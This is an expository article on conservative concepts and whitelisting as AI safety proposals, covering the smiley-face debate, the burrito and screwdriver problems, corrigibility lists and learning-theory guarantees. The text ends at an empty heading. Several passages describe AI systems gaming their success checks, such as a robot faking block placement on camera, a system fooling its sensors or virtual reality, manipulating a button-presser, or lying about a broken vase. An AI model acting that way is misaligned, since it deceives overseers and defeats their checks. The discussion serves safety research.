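# Conservative concept boundaries and whitelisting of permitted effects

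## Why an AI might be told what it may do instead of what it may not

Conservative concept boundaries and whitelisting are related proposals for making AI systems safer by specifying what is allowed. A conservative concept is a rule for a category, such as "screwdriver" or "clean kitchen", that fits the known examples, is fairly simple, and admits as few other things as possible. A whitelist (software engineers also say "allowlist") lists what a system may do or cause, and everything else is forbidden or at least penalized. Most human rules instead list what is forbidden and allow everything else.

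Listing what an AI may not do works poorly if the AI is capable, because somebody has to think of every harm beforehand. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI asked to build a house for a homeless family. The designer can penalise the AI for stripping the neighbours' houses for materials, but any harm the designer didn't think of goes unpenalised.

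An agent is a system that pursues goals through a series of actions. The state is the condition of the agent's world at a given moment, and a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. Reward is a number that scores what happens, and a designer who trains an agent by reward hopes that the policy with the highest total reward is also the one people want. An agent that sorts things into categories can make two kinds of error. Accepting a paper cut-out as a dinner plate is a false positive, and refusing a real plate because its rim is square is a false negative. Conservative designs accept many false negatives to keep false positives rare, because they assume that a wrong refusal usually does little harm while a wrong acceptance might do a great deal.

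### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

Incomplete instructions are a problem partly because an AI may not leave alone the things they omit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard reason in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Taylor and colleagues quote his remark about unconstrained variables at the head of their section on conservative concepts.

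The extremes come from competition for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) formalises this as a theorem. People care about *L* attributes of the world, but the agent's objective, called a proxy, includes only *J* of them and always increases with each. Each omitted attribute has a lowest possible value, and if the optimisation settles on a final state, each ends at that value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by trading a little of it for a little more of an attribute in the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

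Including every attribute people care about does not fix this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that rise with every such attribute but trade one off against another at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. If the set of feasible states is bounded, a catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people would find at least one state on that frontier catastrophic. A home with perfect hygiene and no comfort might be such a state. The theorem does not establish how likely a sensible designer is to choose a catastrophic proxy by accident.

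*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a designer would have to specify an astronomical number of bits about what people want to prevent a sufficiently capable agent from causing catastrophe. With fewer bits, such an agent maximises a flawed proxy and does worse than a policy chosen in ignorance of what people want. The paper also presents a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy improves on the present level of performance, provided that the agent's capabilities are limited enough and that some of the policies available to an uninformed agent are better than others. Neither result is about whitelists, but a whitelist also limits what an optimiser can reach, and Goldilocks' Law gives some reason to think that an agent limited in this way can still be useful.

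Russell was right to write "often". *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that his remark is plausible when an agent pushes a variable as high as it will go, but less obviously true when the variable need only reach some ordinary value. Still, as the title indicates, a modest target is no protection if the agent searches relentlessly, because it can also go to extremes to make a modest result certain. Taylor and colleagues describe a system told to make just 1,000 paperclips, which then spends all its resources on making sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have no fault.

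### The smiling-faces proposal

The best-known illustration began as a serious proposal for avoiding the weakness of prohibitions. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed learned values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their source of reward.

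Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, asked whether such a machine, if it were very powerful, would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. These might fall into the same learned category as smiling human beings, and a given amount of matter yields far more of them. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction that even simple neural networks can learn.

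Yudkowsky (2008) answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is a different task from deciding which things belong together. Suppose the training data contain three smiles marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. Later the AI meets a fourth smile and two molecular smileys. One rule accepts the smile but not the smileys, and another accepts all three. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't favour the one the designer had in mind, and the choice depends on how the AI generalises. It could generalise differently from us in a huge number of ways. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and every way of dividing them into "yes" and "no" is a possible concept.

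Hibbard was right that an AI that could rebuild a galaxy would see that smileys are unlike faces. But it would still need a reason to treat the difference as important. People supply that reason without noticing, because they know why they wanted the smiles.

Yudkowsky added a second argument, which applies even to an AI with a flawless concept of a human smile. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing its programmers, so it looks well behaved. Once it is strong, it can wire human faces into permanent smiles and make copies. These are all genuine smiles by the definition, so the fault lies in how the AI got them.

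Around 2015 and 2016, Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment for Arbital, an online reference work. Arbital's page *Conservative concept boundary* considers how caution would change the same case. An AI with a conservative concept of a smile might accept only smiles on real human heads whose owners are feeling pleasure. If it also planned conservatively, it would produce them only through the kinds of causes that already produce smiles. It might give people existing drugs such as heroin rather than invent new ones, and breed more humans by pregnancy rather than assemble living heads with nanotechnology. This is an improvement on molecular smileys, though the page does not present it as a solution, and it gives a fair idea of how much caution can be expected to achieve on its own.

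### Goal, means and effects

The heroin version already restricts both what counts as the goal and how the AI may reach it. Discussions often conflate these restrictions with a third proposal, which restricts what else may change along the way. The example of a robot that has to clean a kitchen after dinner shows how the three differ.

Suppose the household has shown the robot a dozen examples of a clean kitchen. Under a narrow concept of the goal, the robot aims for a kitchen much like those. A kitchen with dirty plates hidden in the oven doesn't meet this goal, even though the robot hid them by carrying plates, which it does every evening, and changed only where they are.

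Oven cleaner also removes grease from a dinner plate, and the kitchen afterwards closely resembles the approved ones, so the narrow concept doesn't rule it out. The robot avoids oven cleaner because it prefers familiar means. People wash plates with hot water and washing-up liquid, so the robot does the same, and nobody has to foresee that it might use oven cleaner.

A list of permitted effects applies to changes in the world, whatever the aim or method. Plates may go from dirty to clean and from the table to the cupboard, leftovers may go into the fridge, and the stock of detergent may fall. Suppose the robot wipes the small blackboard by the door and erases a phone number. The kitchen is clean by any of the household's examples, and wiping is a familiar method, but erasing writing is not on the list. Researchers call an effect that is not part of the task a side effect.

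The safeguards partly overlap, and how much depends on how the robot describes its world. The list of permitted effects would also have ruled out the oven cleaner if the robot's record of a plate included chemical residue. If the record holds only "dirty" or "clean", the robot can leave poison on the plates while making a permitted change.

These ideas come from several sources. Arbital covers narrow concepts and familiar plans on one page, where the main exercise is making a burrito that is safe to eat. Taylor and colleagues discuss conservative concepts in a separate section, where the danger is an AI that is asked for screwdrivers and makes extremely tiny ones. They cover side effects elsewhere, under impact measures. Alex Turner later implemented the idea of permitted effects as a whitelist of changes in objects.

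### The 2022 list and the argument over it

Yudkowsky presented whitelisting as a general design principle in *planecrash*, a long online novel he was co-writing in 2022. It is among the rules that engineers in the novel's invented civilisation would follow if an emergency forced them to build a powerful AI quickly. Udell (2022) reposted the passage in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it, alter it or switch it off, and does not work against them. Yudkowsky uses the word broadly, for whatever would let a limited machine carry out a task without wrecking the world.

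The first of the list's sixteen entries, that the AI should have no conscious experience, is there for moral reasons. Most of the others are engineering restraints, such as giving the AI a task with definite bounds, letting it stop at an adequate solution, keeping its planning short-term, and putting an off-switch into everything it builds.

Under "conservatism", the AI should solve a problem with an ordinary banana rather than a genetically engineered superbanana if the ordinary one will do. It should also pick an unsurprising solution at each step of its thinking, but not the least surprising one, since a solution that is extremely ordinary may be odd in some other way. The entry is therefore more about the means the AI uses than about the boundaries of its goal, which the 2016 agenda used the word "conservative" to describe.

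Under the one-sentence entry on "whitelisting", every part of the system that draws a boundary, whether inside the system or in the outside world, should do so by "ruling things in". This covers more than a list of permitted effects. Another entry, "domaining", extends the idea to knowledge, so that the AI should find out only what it needs to know for its task. None of these entries includes an algorithm.

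Unlike the other entries, the final one describes an AI that understands corrigibility as a single general principle, well enough to invent safeguards its builders forgot. The fictional engineers advise against attempting this in a hurry. The principle is deep and elegant but much harder to pin down than the other entries, and builders who could trust a machine with it should be building something better than an emergency device. The same passage also describes a weakness of the separate safeguards. If designers feel a need to restrict an AI, this implies that they expect its aims to conflict with theirs, and they are running a search that would hurt them if it found the wrong option early. The engineers would remove this conflict if they had time, and they intend the list for when they don't.

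Before publishing his list of corrigibility principles, Yudkowsky challenged readers in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* to write a better one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction. He wanted to know what in a system's construction or workings would make it corrigible, and he thought there might be a simple answer. An AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house could own up, quietly sweep up the pieces, or attempt a feeble cover-up, and the owner would rate each of these lower than the one before. It could also buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out, which would earn the highest rating of all. Highly rated behaviour thus falls into two groups, honest and dishonest, separated by behaviour that earns low ratings. If that pattern is general, the line between honest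 and dishonest success does not depend on exactly where anyone draws it, and an AI might learn it fairly easily.

Christiano admitted that he could not write down a formal space of behaviours in which the two groups are separate, and said that if anyone could, the problem would probably be solved. He also guessed that judgements of rival lists would depend on taste. Thomas Kwa, commenting under Udell's post, at first thought this guess had proved right, but after talking to Yudkowsky he came to see the list as "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still with a large element of taste. Nobody in the exchange had experimental evidence. Max Harms has since gone further than Christiano, arguing in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views of its own about how the world ought to be.

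Jan Kulveit was one of the readers who took up the challenge. He wrote fifteen items in about forty minutes, but conservatism and whitelisting are not among them. A later post, *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, tests his list against the idea that a thing is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool. People make plans with gaps to fill in later, and a good tool fills a gap without disturbing the rest of the plan. A screwdriver that shoots flames out of the back is therefore a bad tool. It follows that a good tool has no side effects and, with a little more argument, that its user can see what is going on and correct it. Several of Kulveit's other items also follow, but some do not, and the post rejects two outright. One of these is a requirement for explanations from an independent "translator" system, which the post rejects because screwdrivers don't need one.

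The derivation defines a side effect as whatever might interfere with the parts of a plan outside the gap, but leaves open which features of the world count. One reader proposed a definition based on a whitelist, in which a corrigible AI obeys commands and produces effects only through causal pathways that its operators have approved. The AI presents its plan with all the effects it can predict, and the operators strike out what they dislike. If it discovers a new pathway while carrying out the plan, it halts safely and asks. Side effects are acceptable as long as the operators know of them and approve. The rule also covers the AI's dealings with the operators, so it may not win their approval by a route they have not approved, which leads to an infinite regress. The reader's only suggestion was to build a few approved pathways into the design from the start.

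## How a conservative concept is drawn from examples

All of these proposals need a way to get from a few approved examples to a rule that covers new cases. On Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a learner who asks whether each of seven numbers belongs to a category someone has in mind. The learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the category and that 4, 14 and 28 are not.

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule that fits the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, but it admits −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples except that they are odd. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly longer and admits nine numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" drops 9 and 15, leaving seven, but the learner needs the concept of a prime. The bare list "3, 5, 13 and 19" admits only those four, so a learner that adopts it can never accept a new number. Yudkowsky counted the odd numbers and the primes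 from 3 to 19 as both simple and conservative, and the bare list as conservative but not simple.

He gave no formula, but an easy way to write the trade-off is

score = *L* + *w* × *N*

where *L* is the length of the rule, *N* is the number of cases it admits, and *w* is a weight that fixes how much each extra case counts against it. The learner looks only at rules that fit all seven answers and picks the one with the lowest score. To keep the counts finite, suppose that the only numbers are those from 1 to 100, of which 50 are odd. Suppose also that the four rules have lengths of 2, 4, 5 and 8 in some notation. These lengths are invented, but they show what the weight does. The lowest score in each column is in bold.

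| Rule | *L* | *N* | *w* = 0.01 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 2 | 50 | **2.5** | 12 | 42 | 102 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 4 | 9 | 4.09 | **5.8** | 11.2 | 22 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 5 | 7 | 5.07 | 6.4 | **10.6** | 19 |
| 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 8 | 4 | 8.04 | 8.8 | 11.2 | **16** |

Each rule ranks first at some weight. "All odd numbers" ranks first up to a weight of about 0.05, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 up to 0.5, and the primes up to 1. The seven answers give no reason to prefer one weight to another.

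The choice of rule also depends on how length is counted. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* doubted that the bare list is more complex than the rule about primes, because a learner needs more examples before the definition of a prime is worth including. If the definition raises the length of that rule from 5 to 9, the rule loses to the bare list at every weight, because it is both longer and broader. The rule would win if the learner had seen all seven primes from 3 to 19, because a bare list of them would admit the same numbers but have a length of 14 on the same scale.

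Another commenter thought that a conservative concept might be what a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) learns under a heavy penalty for false positives. But all four rules sort the seven numbers correctly, so no penalty on training errors, however heavy, would favor one over the others. Yudkowsky replied that avoiding false positives is the point of every classifier, and that the hard part is unnoticed ambiguity in the training data.

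Language models seem to favour short rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) tested several models on invented categories of numbers, and they did better when the category had a shorter logical description. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on a task much like Yudkowsky's. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of participants thought that 41 was likely to come from the same source. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted 41 in every run, on the grounds that it is also odd. There were only 11 participants, and the researchers chose this case because people and models disagreed sharply. Still, the narrower rule "odd numbers from 15 to 39" also fits the examples and would have excluded 41.

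An older model, OpenAI's o1-mini, behaved differently when given fewer examples. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave it 255 sets of one to four numbers and asked about every number from 1 to 100. After one example, the model accepted little else, while people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples. After several examples, it followed mathematical rules and gave almost no weight to how close a number was to the examples. The first response resembles the bare list and the second resembles "all odd numbers", so neither is what Yudkowsky wanted.

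### Counting the cases

There is a less arbitrary way to set the weight. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, assumed that a teacher picks examples at random from inside the category. If the category *h* has |*h*| members, the probability of drawing a particular series of *n* examples is

P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)^*n*

Randomly drawn examples are more probable under a small category that contains them all than under a large one, and the ratio grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum called this the size principle. For example, four random draws that all fall among the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19 are about 950 times as probable if they come from those nine numbers as if they come from all 50 odd numbers up to 100. In logarithms, the penalty on size is *n* × log |*h*|, where *n* is the number of examples and |*h*|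 is the size of the category, so the number of examples sets the weight of the penalty, rather than a value chosen by hand.

The principle fails in Yudkowsky's own example because the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. The answers therefore carry no information about the category's size, and they give equal support to every rule that fits them. To use the principle, trainers have to supply positive examples drawn fairly from the category.

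Tenenbaum also tested how far people generalize beyond their examples. Six people saw dots on a screen, each representing a healthy combination of insulin and cholesterol levels, and had to guess the rectangle the dots came from. They drew rectangles larger than the area the dots covered. The margin was wider when the dots were more spread out, and narrower when there were more of them. A learner that always takes the smallest rectangle around the dots would leave no margin, which Tenenbaum considered extremely conservative when there are few examples. But his model describes which category is probably the true one, and a designer who fears false positives might want a tighter boundary.

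Both the weight and the size principle require a way to measure how much a rule admits, and the proposal for conservative concepts doesn't supply one. Whole numbers up to 100 are easy to count, but physical objects vary continuously, so a designer has to measure a volume of possibilities, and the result depends on the scale. Suppose screwdrivers can have any length up to a metre. On an ordinary ruler, those shorter than a millimetre take up a thousandth of the range, so excluding them barely narrows the rule. On a logarithmic scale that starts at a nanometre, they take up two thirds of the range, so excluding them narrows the rule a great deal.

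*Open-Category Classification*, a blog post about classifiers that can answer "I don't know", makes the proposal more concrete. It adds two penalties to the usual training loss, one for a complex classifier and one for the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known category. This share is hard to compute because there are far too many possible colour images to check, and random sampling would reveal little. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, a computer can calculate the share exactly. Neural networks are harder. The post's preferred approach is to compress images into a description with fewer dimensions and then probe for the edge of each category, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A reader also pointed out that if the penalty on this share multiplies the other losses instead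 of adding to them, the classifier can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### A sixth burrito

Yudkowsky's burrito problem is to have a powerful AI make something that really is a burrito and is safe to eat. The trainers show it five burritos and five other things. If the AI looks for the simplest rule that separates them, it has no reason to add "and not poisonous", because none of the five other things was a poisoned burrito. The trainers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still allow ricin, and if they add ricin as well, it might still allow radioactive iodine-131.

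With a conservative concept, the trainers wouldn't have to think of any of these. They would only have to show the AI burritos that happen to contain no poison. A rule like "tortilla, rice, beans, meat and cheese in roughly these amounts" excludes all three poisons, as well as poisons nobody has heard of.

The rule has to include the word "roughly" because the AI can't make a sixth burrito that matches one of the first five molecule for molecule. But two good burritos might differ by a gram of salt, whereas far less than a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill, so equal tolerance for every ingredient would be too loose for the toxin or too tight for the salt. The behaviour of Tenenbaum's subjects suggests a partial remedy, allowing a wider margin where the examples vary more. The five burritos differ in salt and not in toxin, so the boundary would be loose for salt and tight for toxin. This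 works only if the AI's description of a burrito includes its toxin content.

A poisoned burrito and a wholesome one can produce identical images, so a boundary drawn among images can't separate them. Yudkowsky concluded that the boundary has to be drawn around the causes of what the AI sees, as the AI models them. A commenter on Arbital relayed a real example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to bring about whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block where it looked, on camera, as if it were in the slot, though it was far away from it. The commenter thought the team had fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

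Taylor and colleagues doubted that extra sensors would be enough for a highly capable system. In their example, a system has to put a sandwich in a room, and it judges its success by a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. It could hold a printed picture in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person. They suggested that the system instead remember one state of the world, *G*, in which there certainly is a sandwich, and score any other state *S* by how closely it resembles *G*:

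*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²

Here φ reduces a full description of the world to a short list of features. If the system picks features that help it predict what it would observe after various actions, the picture and the sandwich now have different features, because moving the camera would reveal that the picture is only a picture.

This still fails if the system plugs its own sensors into a virtual reality, since no later action would reveal the deception. Taylor and colleagues proposed allowing only features that change slowly. Just before entering the virtual reality, the system could still turn back and find no sandwich, so its features at that moment should be far from those of *G*. Because the features change slowly, they must still be far from *G* a moment later. The argument is plausible, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that it needed formal work and experiments.

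The AI also has to follow the right chain of causes. Yudkowsky imagined one user waving strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam while a second user, in a control room, presses a button for each strawberry. Both "strawberries" and "whatever makes the second user press the button" fit the training data. An AI that learned the latter concept might study the second user's psychology and get the button pressed without any strawberries. One suggestion on the same page is to force the concept to link the object to the button without passing through the person.

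### Ordinary screwdrivers

In their section on conservative concepts, Taylor and colleagues set these problems aside by assuming that the system has detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The system then has to make a screwdriver, preferably a fairly average one. The simplest concept may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make. The smallest possible concept includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. Since the system can't copy any of those to the precision of the scan, it might report that it can't make a screwdriver at all.

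The obvious method is to train a classifier and then make the object it scores highest as a screwdriver. But a classifier is reliable only if the negative examples it was trained on resemble the ones it is later used on, and searching for the highest score leads to strange objects that the training set hardly covers. Engineers can find some of these objects, label them correctly and retrain the classifier. However, people often find it hard to say what a very odd object is, and neural networks trained this way still have other weaknesses of the same sort.

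Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Taylor and colleagues expected it to have much the same problem. By default it would learn a simple distinction between good and bad cases, and an agent that maximised the resulting reward would again end up in edge cases.

A generative adversarial network seems closer to what they wanted, because it is trained to make objects that resemble the examples. One part, which they call the actor, makes objects, and another, the critic, tries to tell them from the real ones. But the system may be much better at detecting differences than at eliminating them. If the actor doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers, the critic can reject everything it makes. Image generators have since become very good at producing new faces that look real, so the method is less hopeless than this suggests.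 However, an image generator can give a pixel any colour, while a system that makes physical objects is limited to the paint available.

Taylor and colleagues suggested reducing each scan to its important features and requiring new screwdrivers to match the old ones only in those. The actor then doesn't have to reproduce the shade of paint if it isn't an important feature. But the program that picks out the features can be fooled, and some weird object may count as a match. They hoped anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, might catch some of these objects.

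The other suggestion was to define the conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. The learner keeps every plausible rule and accepts a case only if it is positive under all of them. Learning theory offers guarantees for some learners of this kind, which answer "I don't know" when their rules give different answers. With all four rules for the number example in play, the learner accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19, because the bare list excludes everything else. If it discards the bare list as too complicated to be plausible, it also accepts 7, 11 and 17. The trade-off between length and size therefore remains, because someone still has to decide which rules are too complicated to keep.

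Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts "are a natural kind", meaning a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. They had intuitions about which concepts are reasonable, but no definition. The number example gives some reason for doubt, because the answer depends on the weight, the notation and the way of counting. If there is no natural choice for these, designers may have to choose them again for every concept, which would require knowing a good deal about what could go wrong.

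Even a narrow, well-chosen boundary may contain a dangerous case, and Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that a powerful search might find it. He considered a second test, which would reject any object that was the only one in the concept with some special property the search was looking for. But the test might reject everything the AI plans to make, because being planned by the AI is itself a special property.

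### Christiano's objection

Christiano (2016) questioned whether anyone needs to work on conservative concepts directly. He suggested on Arbital that the AI should have a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which is different from making the most burrito-like thing. He granted that this depends on having a good distribution, but thought Yudkowsky's approach did too.

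The number example shows why this is attractive. Suppose the learner gives each of the four rules some probability. Three of the rules admit each of 7, 11 and 17, two admit 9 and 15, and only one admits 21. A learner that picks the new number most likely to be right will choose 7, 11 or 17, so it behaves conservatively even without a penalty on broad rules.

Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that the two approaches are equivalent. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness, or go even further in the direction from stale to fresh. Considering many hypotheses doesn't help if each only sets a minimum freshness, because an object fresher than any real burrito would satisfy them all. It would help if one hypothesis also set a maximum, but Yudkowsky didn't think the AI would obviously include such a hypothesis. He also worried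 that the AI might learn how people recognise burritos and then produce a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is one.

He conceded that, with enough imagination about possible hypotheses, trying to satisfy all of them might amount to conservatism, and that perhaps simply maximising the probability would too. He still argued on practical grounds that building in narrow concepts directly might be easier for systems that aren't far beyond human ability.

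Three days later Christiano distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and he felt "hopeless" about this. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever a certain judge would call a burrito, given enough time. People can actually run this judging process, and the only worry is that the AI will make mistakes about its verdicts. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then use it, because making definite burritos earns high reward. The agent would learn to be cautious, so nobody would have to design caution separately.

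Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a machine whose ratings no AI could corrupt, either by seizing the reward channel or by using a poison unknown to the machine's builders. Generalising cautiously from sample burritos also sounded much simpler to him than defining an ideal judge, which might have to recognise every poison that people could detect with unlimited computing power.

Christiano replied that it depends on how strong the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but he thought, though he wasn't certain, that one modestly more powerful than the burrito maker would be enough. A judge that checks only 1% of burritos can use 50 times the maker's resources on each check while increasing total resource use by only 50%. The judge could also assess each step of a plan before the AI takes it, inspect the maker's computations, and change the maker's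 training to make those computations easier to understand. The maker might still think of a deception that hadn't occurred to the judge, and Christiano called solving this the biggest open problem for his approach.

Christiano's argument requires a judge that can outwit the maker and ratings that the maker can't interfere with. It also requires that early mistakes do little harm, since an agent that learns from reward may have to get some burritos wrong first. Checking steps in advance would help with that. Yudkowsky's argument requires that a narrow concept be easier to build than a good judge, and that the boundary survive a determined search for loopholes. The number example supports Christiano's claim that a learner with the right hypotheses will be cautious without special instructions. It doesn't show how the learner gets those hypotheses, and the stale burritos are a reason to think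 this could go badly wrong.

In a wider discussion on Arbital, Christiano argued that most such safety problems can become ordinary learning problems, and that experiments would then show which of them are hard. He added that hand-coded solutions have a poor record in AI, so it makes sense to try learning first. Yudkowsky worried that the experiments might not settle the matter in time. A simple system might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its test cases were just like its training cases, which would reveal little about how a far more capable system would handle untested options. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

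## What learning theory guarantees about narrow concepts

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, includes a rule that behaves much like a conservative concept and comes with a guarantee. The designer chooses a class, the set of concepts the learner may pick from, and the learner picks the smallest concept in the class that contains every positive example. *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) calls this the Closure algorithm, though a plainer name is the tightest-fit rule.

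The rule needs a class of concepts that is closed under intersection, meaning that every overlap of its concepts is also in the class. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes of a chart form such a class, because the overlap of two of them is also a rectangle. If two concepts both contain all the examples, so does their overlap. In a class closed under intersection, the overlap of all the concepts that fit the examples is therefore itself a concept, and it is the smallest one that fits. Discs are not closed under intersection, because the overlap of two discs is a lens. There is always a smallest disc around the examples, but it can extend beyond the true one.

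If the true concept belongs to the class and every positive example is in fact positive, then the true concept is one of those that fit the examples. The overlap of those concepts therefore lies entirely inside it, so everything the learner admits is correct. This holds for each admitted case individually, however it was found. Even if a powerful search goes through billions of candidates and picks the strangest one the learner admits, that candidate still belongs to the category.

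A low average error rate offers no such protection. If one burrito in a million is poisoned, a classifier that accepts them all is right 99.9999% of the time when burritos are picked at random. But a system that searches for the cheapest burrito might choose the poisoned one every time.

### How many examples a box needs

A learner that admits nothing makes no false positives either, so the rule is useful only if it also admits most good cases. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the example of "medium build", defined for men as a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height of 5'4" to 6'0". The learner isn't given these limits. It sees the heights and weights of some men of medium build and draws the smallest rectangle around those points.

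This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner's only mistakes are refusals in the gap between the two. To bound them, mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough that a randomly drawn good case falls in it with probability at least ε/4. If every strip contains an example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, and the gap holds at most a share ε of the good cases. The probability that *m* examples all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*/4). The probability that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times that. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

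*m* ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

With *d* features the rectangle becomes a box with 2*d* sides, and the same argument gives

*m* ≥ (2*d*/ε) ln(2*d*/δ)

A designer who wants to be 95% sure of refusing no more than 5% of good cases sets both ε and δ to 0.05. The formula then gives 351 positive examples for two features and about 33,200 for 100. It assumes nothing about how the features vary or whether they are related, but it does assume that later good cases come from the same source as the examples. The guarantee against false positives doesn't depend on that assumption.

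Darnstädt (2014), in *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, proved a sharper result for all classes closed under intersection. The number of examples the rule needs grows no faster than (*v* + log(1/δ))/ε, where *v* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class is. For boxes, *v* is 2*d*. In general, no learner can improve on this rate, even one that makes both false positives and false negatives. A learner that avoids false positives therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples, as long as the assumptions hold.

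One of those assumptions is that every example labelled positive really is positive. As Floyd and Warmuth point out, the smallest rectangle depends only on the topmost, bottom, leftmost and rightmost positive examples. With 100 features, at most 200 examples determine the boundary, however many the learner has seen, so a person could check them by hand. But if a trainer labels a single poisoned burrito as good, the rectangle expands to include that dose of poison and every smaller one.

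In the burrito problem, if the AI tests for a poison and the sample burritos contain none, the rule excludes any burrito with a measurable amount of it. The rule offers no protection from a poison the AI doesn't measure. Extra measurements close such gaps, but each adds two sides to the box and so raises the number of examples needed.

Five burritos are far too few for 100 features. If good burritos vary continuously and independently in all 100, a new one has a 2/3 probability of falling within the range of the first five on any given feature. The probability that it does so on all 100 is about 2.5 in a billion billion, so an inspector who required this would refuse practically every good burrito. This is less of a problem for a cook, who only has to make one burrito that fits and can aim for the middle of each range, provided no range is narrower than the cook's precision.

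### Classes that are too small or too large

The guarantee fails if the true concept isn't in the class. Men of medium build don't fill a rectangle of heights and weights, because taller men weigh more. Suppose the examples include a man of 5'4" who weighs 150 pounds and a man of 6'0" who weighs 185. Both have a body mass index between 25 and 26. The smallest rectangle around the examples also contains a man of 5'4" who weighs 185 pounds, and his index of nearly 32 counts as obese. A search that pushes features to extremes would tend to reach corners like this, and a box with 100 features has 2^100 corners.

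The designer can respond by enlarging the class to all convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents or holes. The tightest fit around a typical set of medium-built men is then a slanting band that leaves out the heavy short man. Convex shapes are closed under intersection, so the guarantee holds again if the true concept is convex. But the learner may now refuse far more good cases. Suppose the true concept is a disc and all the good cases that ever turn up lie on its rim. The tightest convex shape around any number of examples is a polygon with the examples as its corners. It touches the rim only at those corners, so the learner refuses every good case it hasn't already seen.

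The largest class contains every possible set, so it must include the true concept. But the tightest fit is then just the list of examples, like the list in Yudkowsky's number example. The designer no longer has to set a weight for the size of a rule, but choosing the class involves much the same decision.

Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, studied learners that see only positive examples and must choose a concept from the class that lies inside the true one. The paper proves that they can do this with a reasonable number of examples exactly when the class is closed under intersection and doesn't contain too many concepts.

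The class of discs is not closed under intersection, because two discs can overlap in a lens. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over such a lens. Either disc might be the true concept, so a safe choice has to lie inside both. No disc inside the lens covers all of it, so the learner has to leave out some of the good cases, however many examples it sees. Helmbold and colleagues note that a designer can always embed such a class in a larger one that is closed, though the larger class may be much more flexible and so need many more examples. If the discs can be any size, their intersections include every bounded convex shape, and the learner faces the problem of the rim again.

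### Answering "I don't know"

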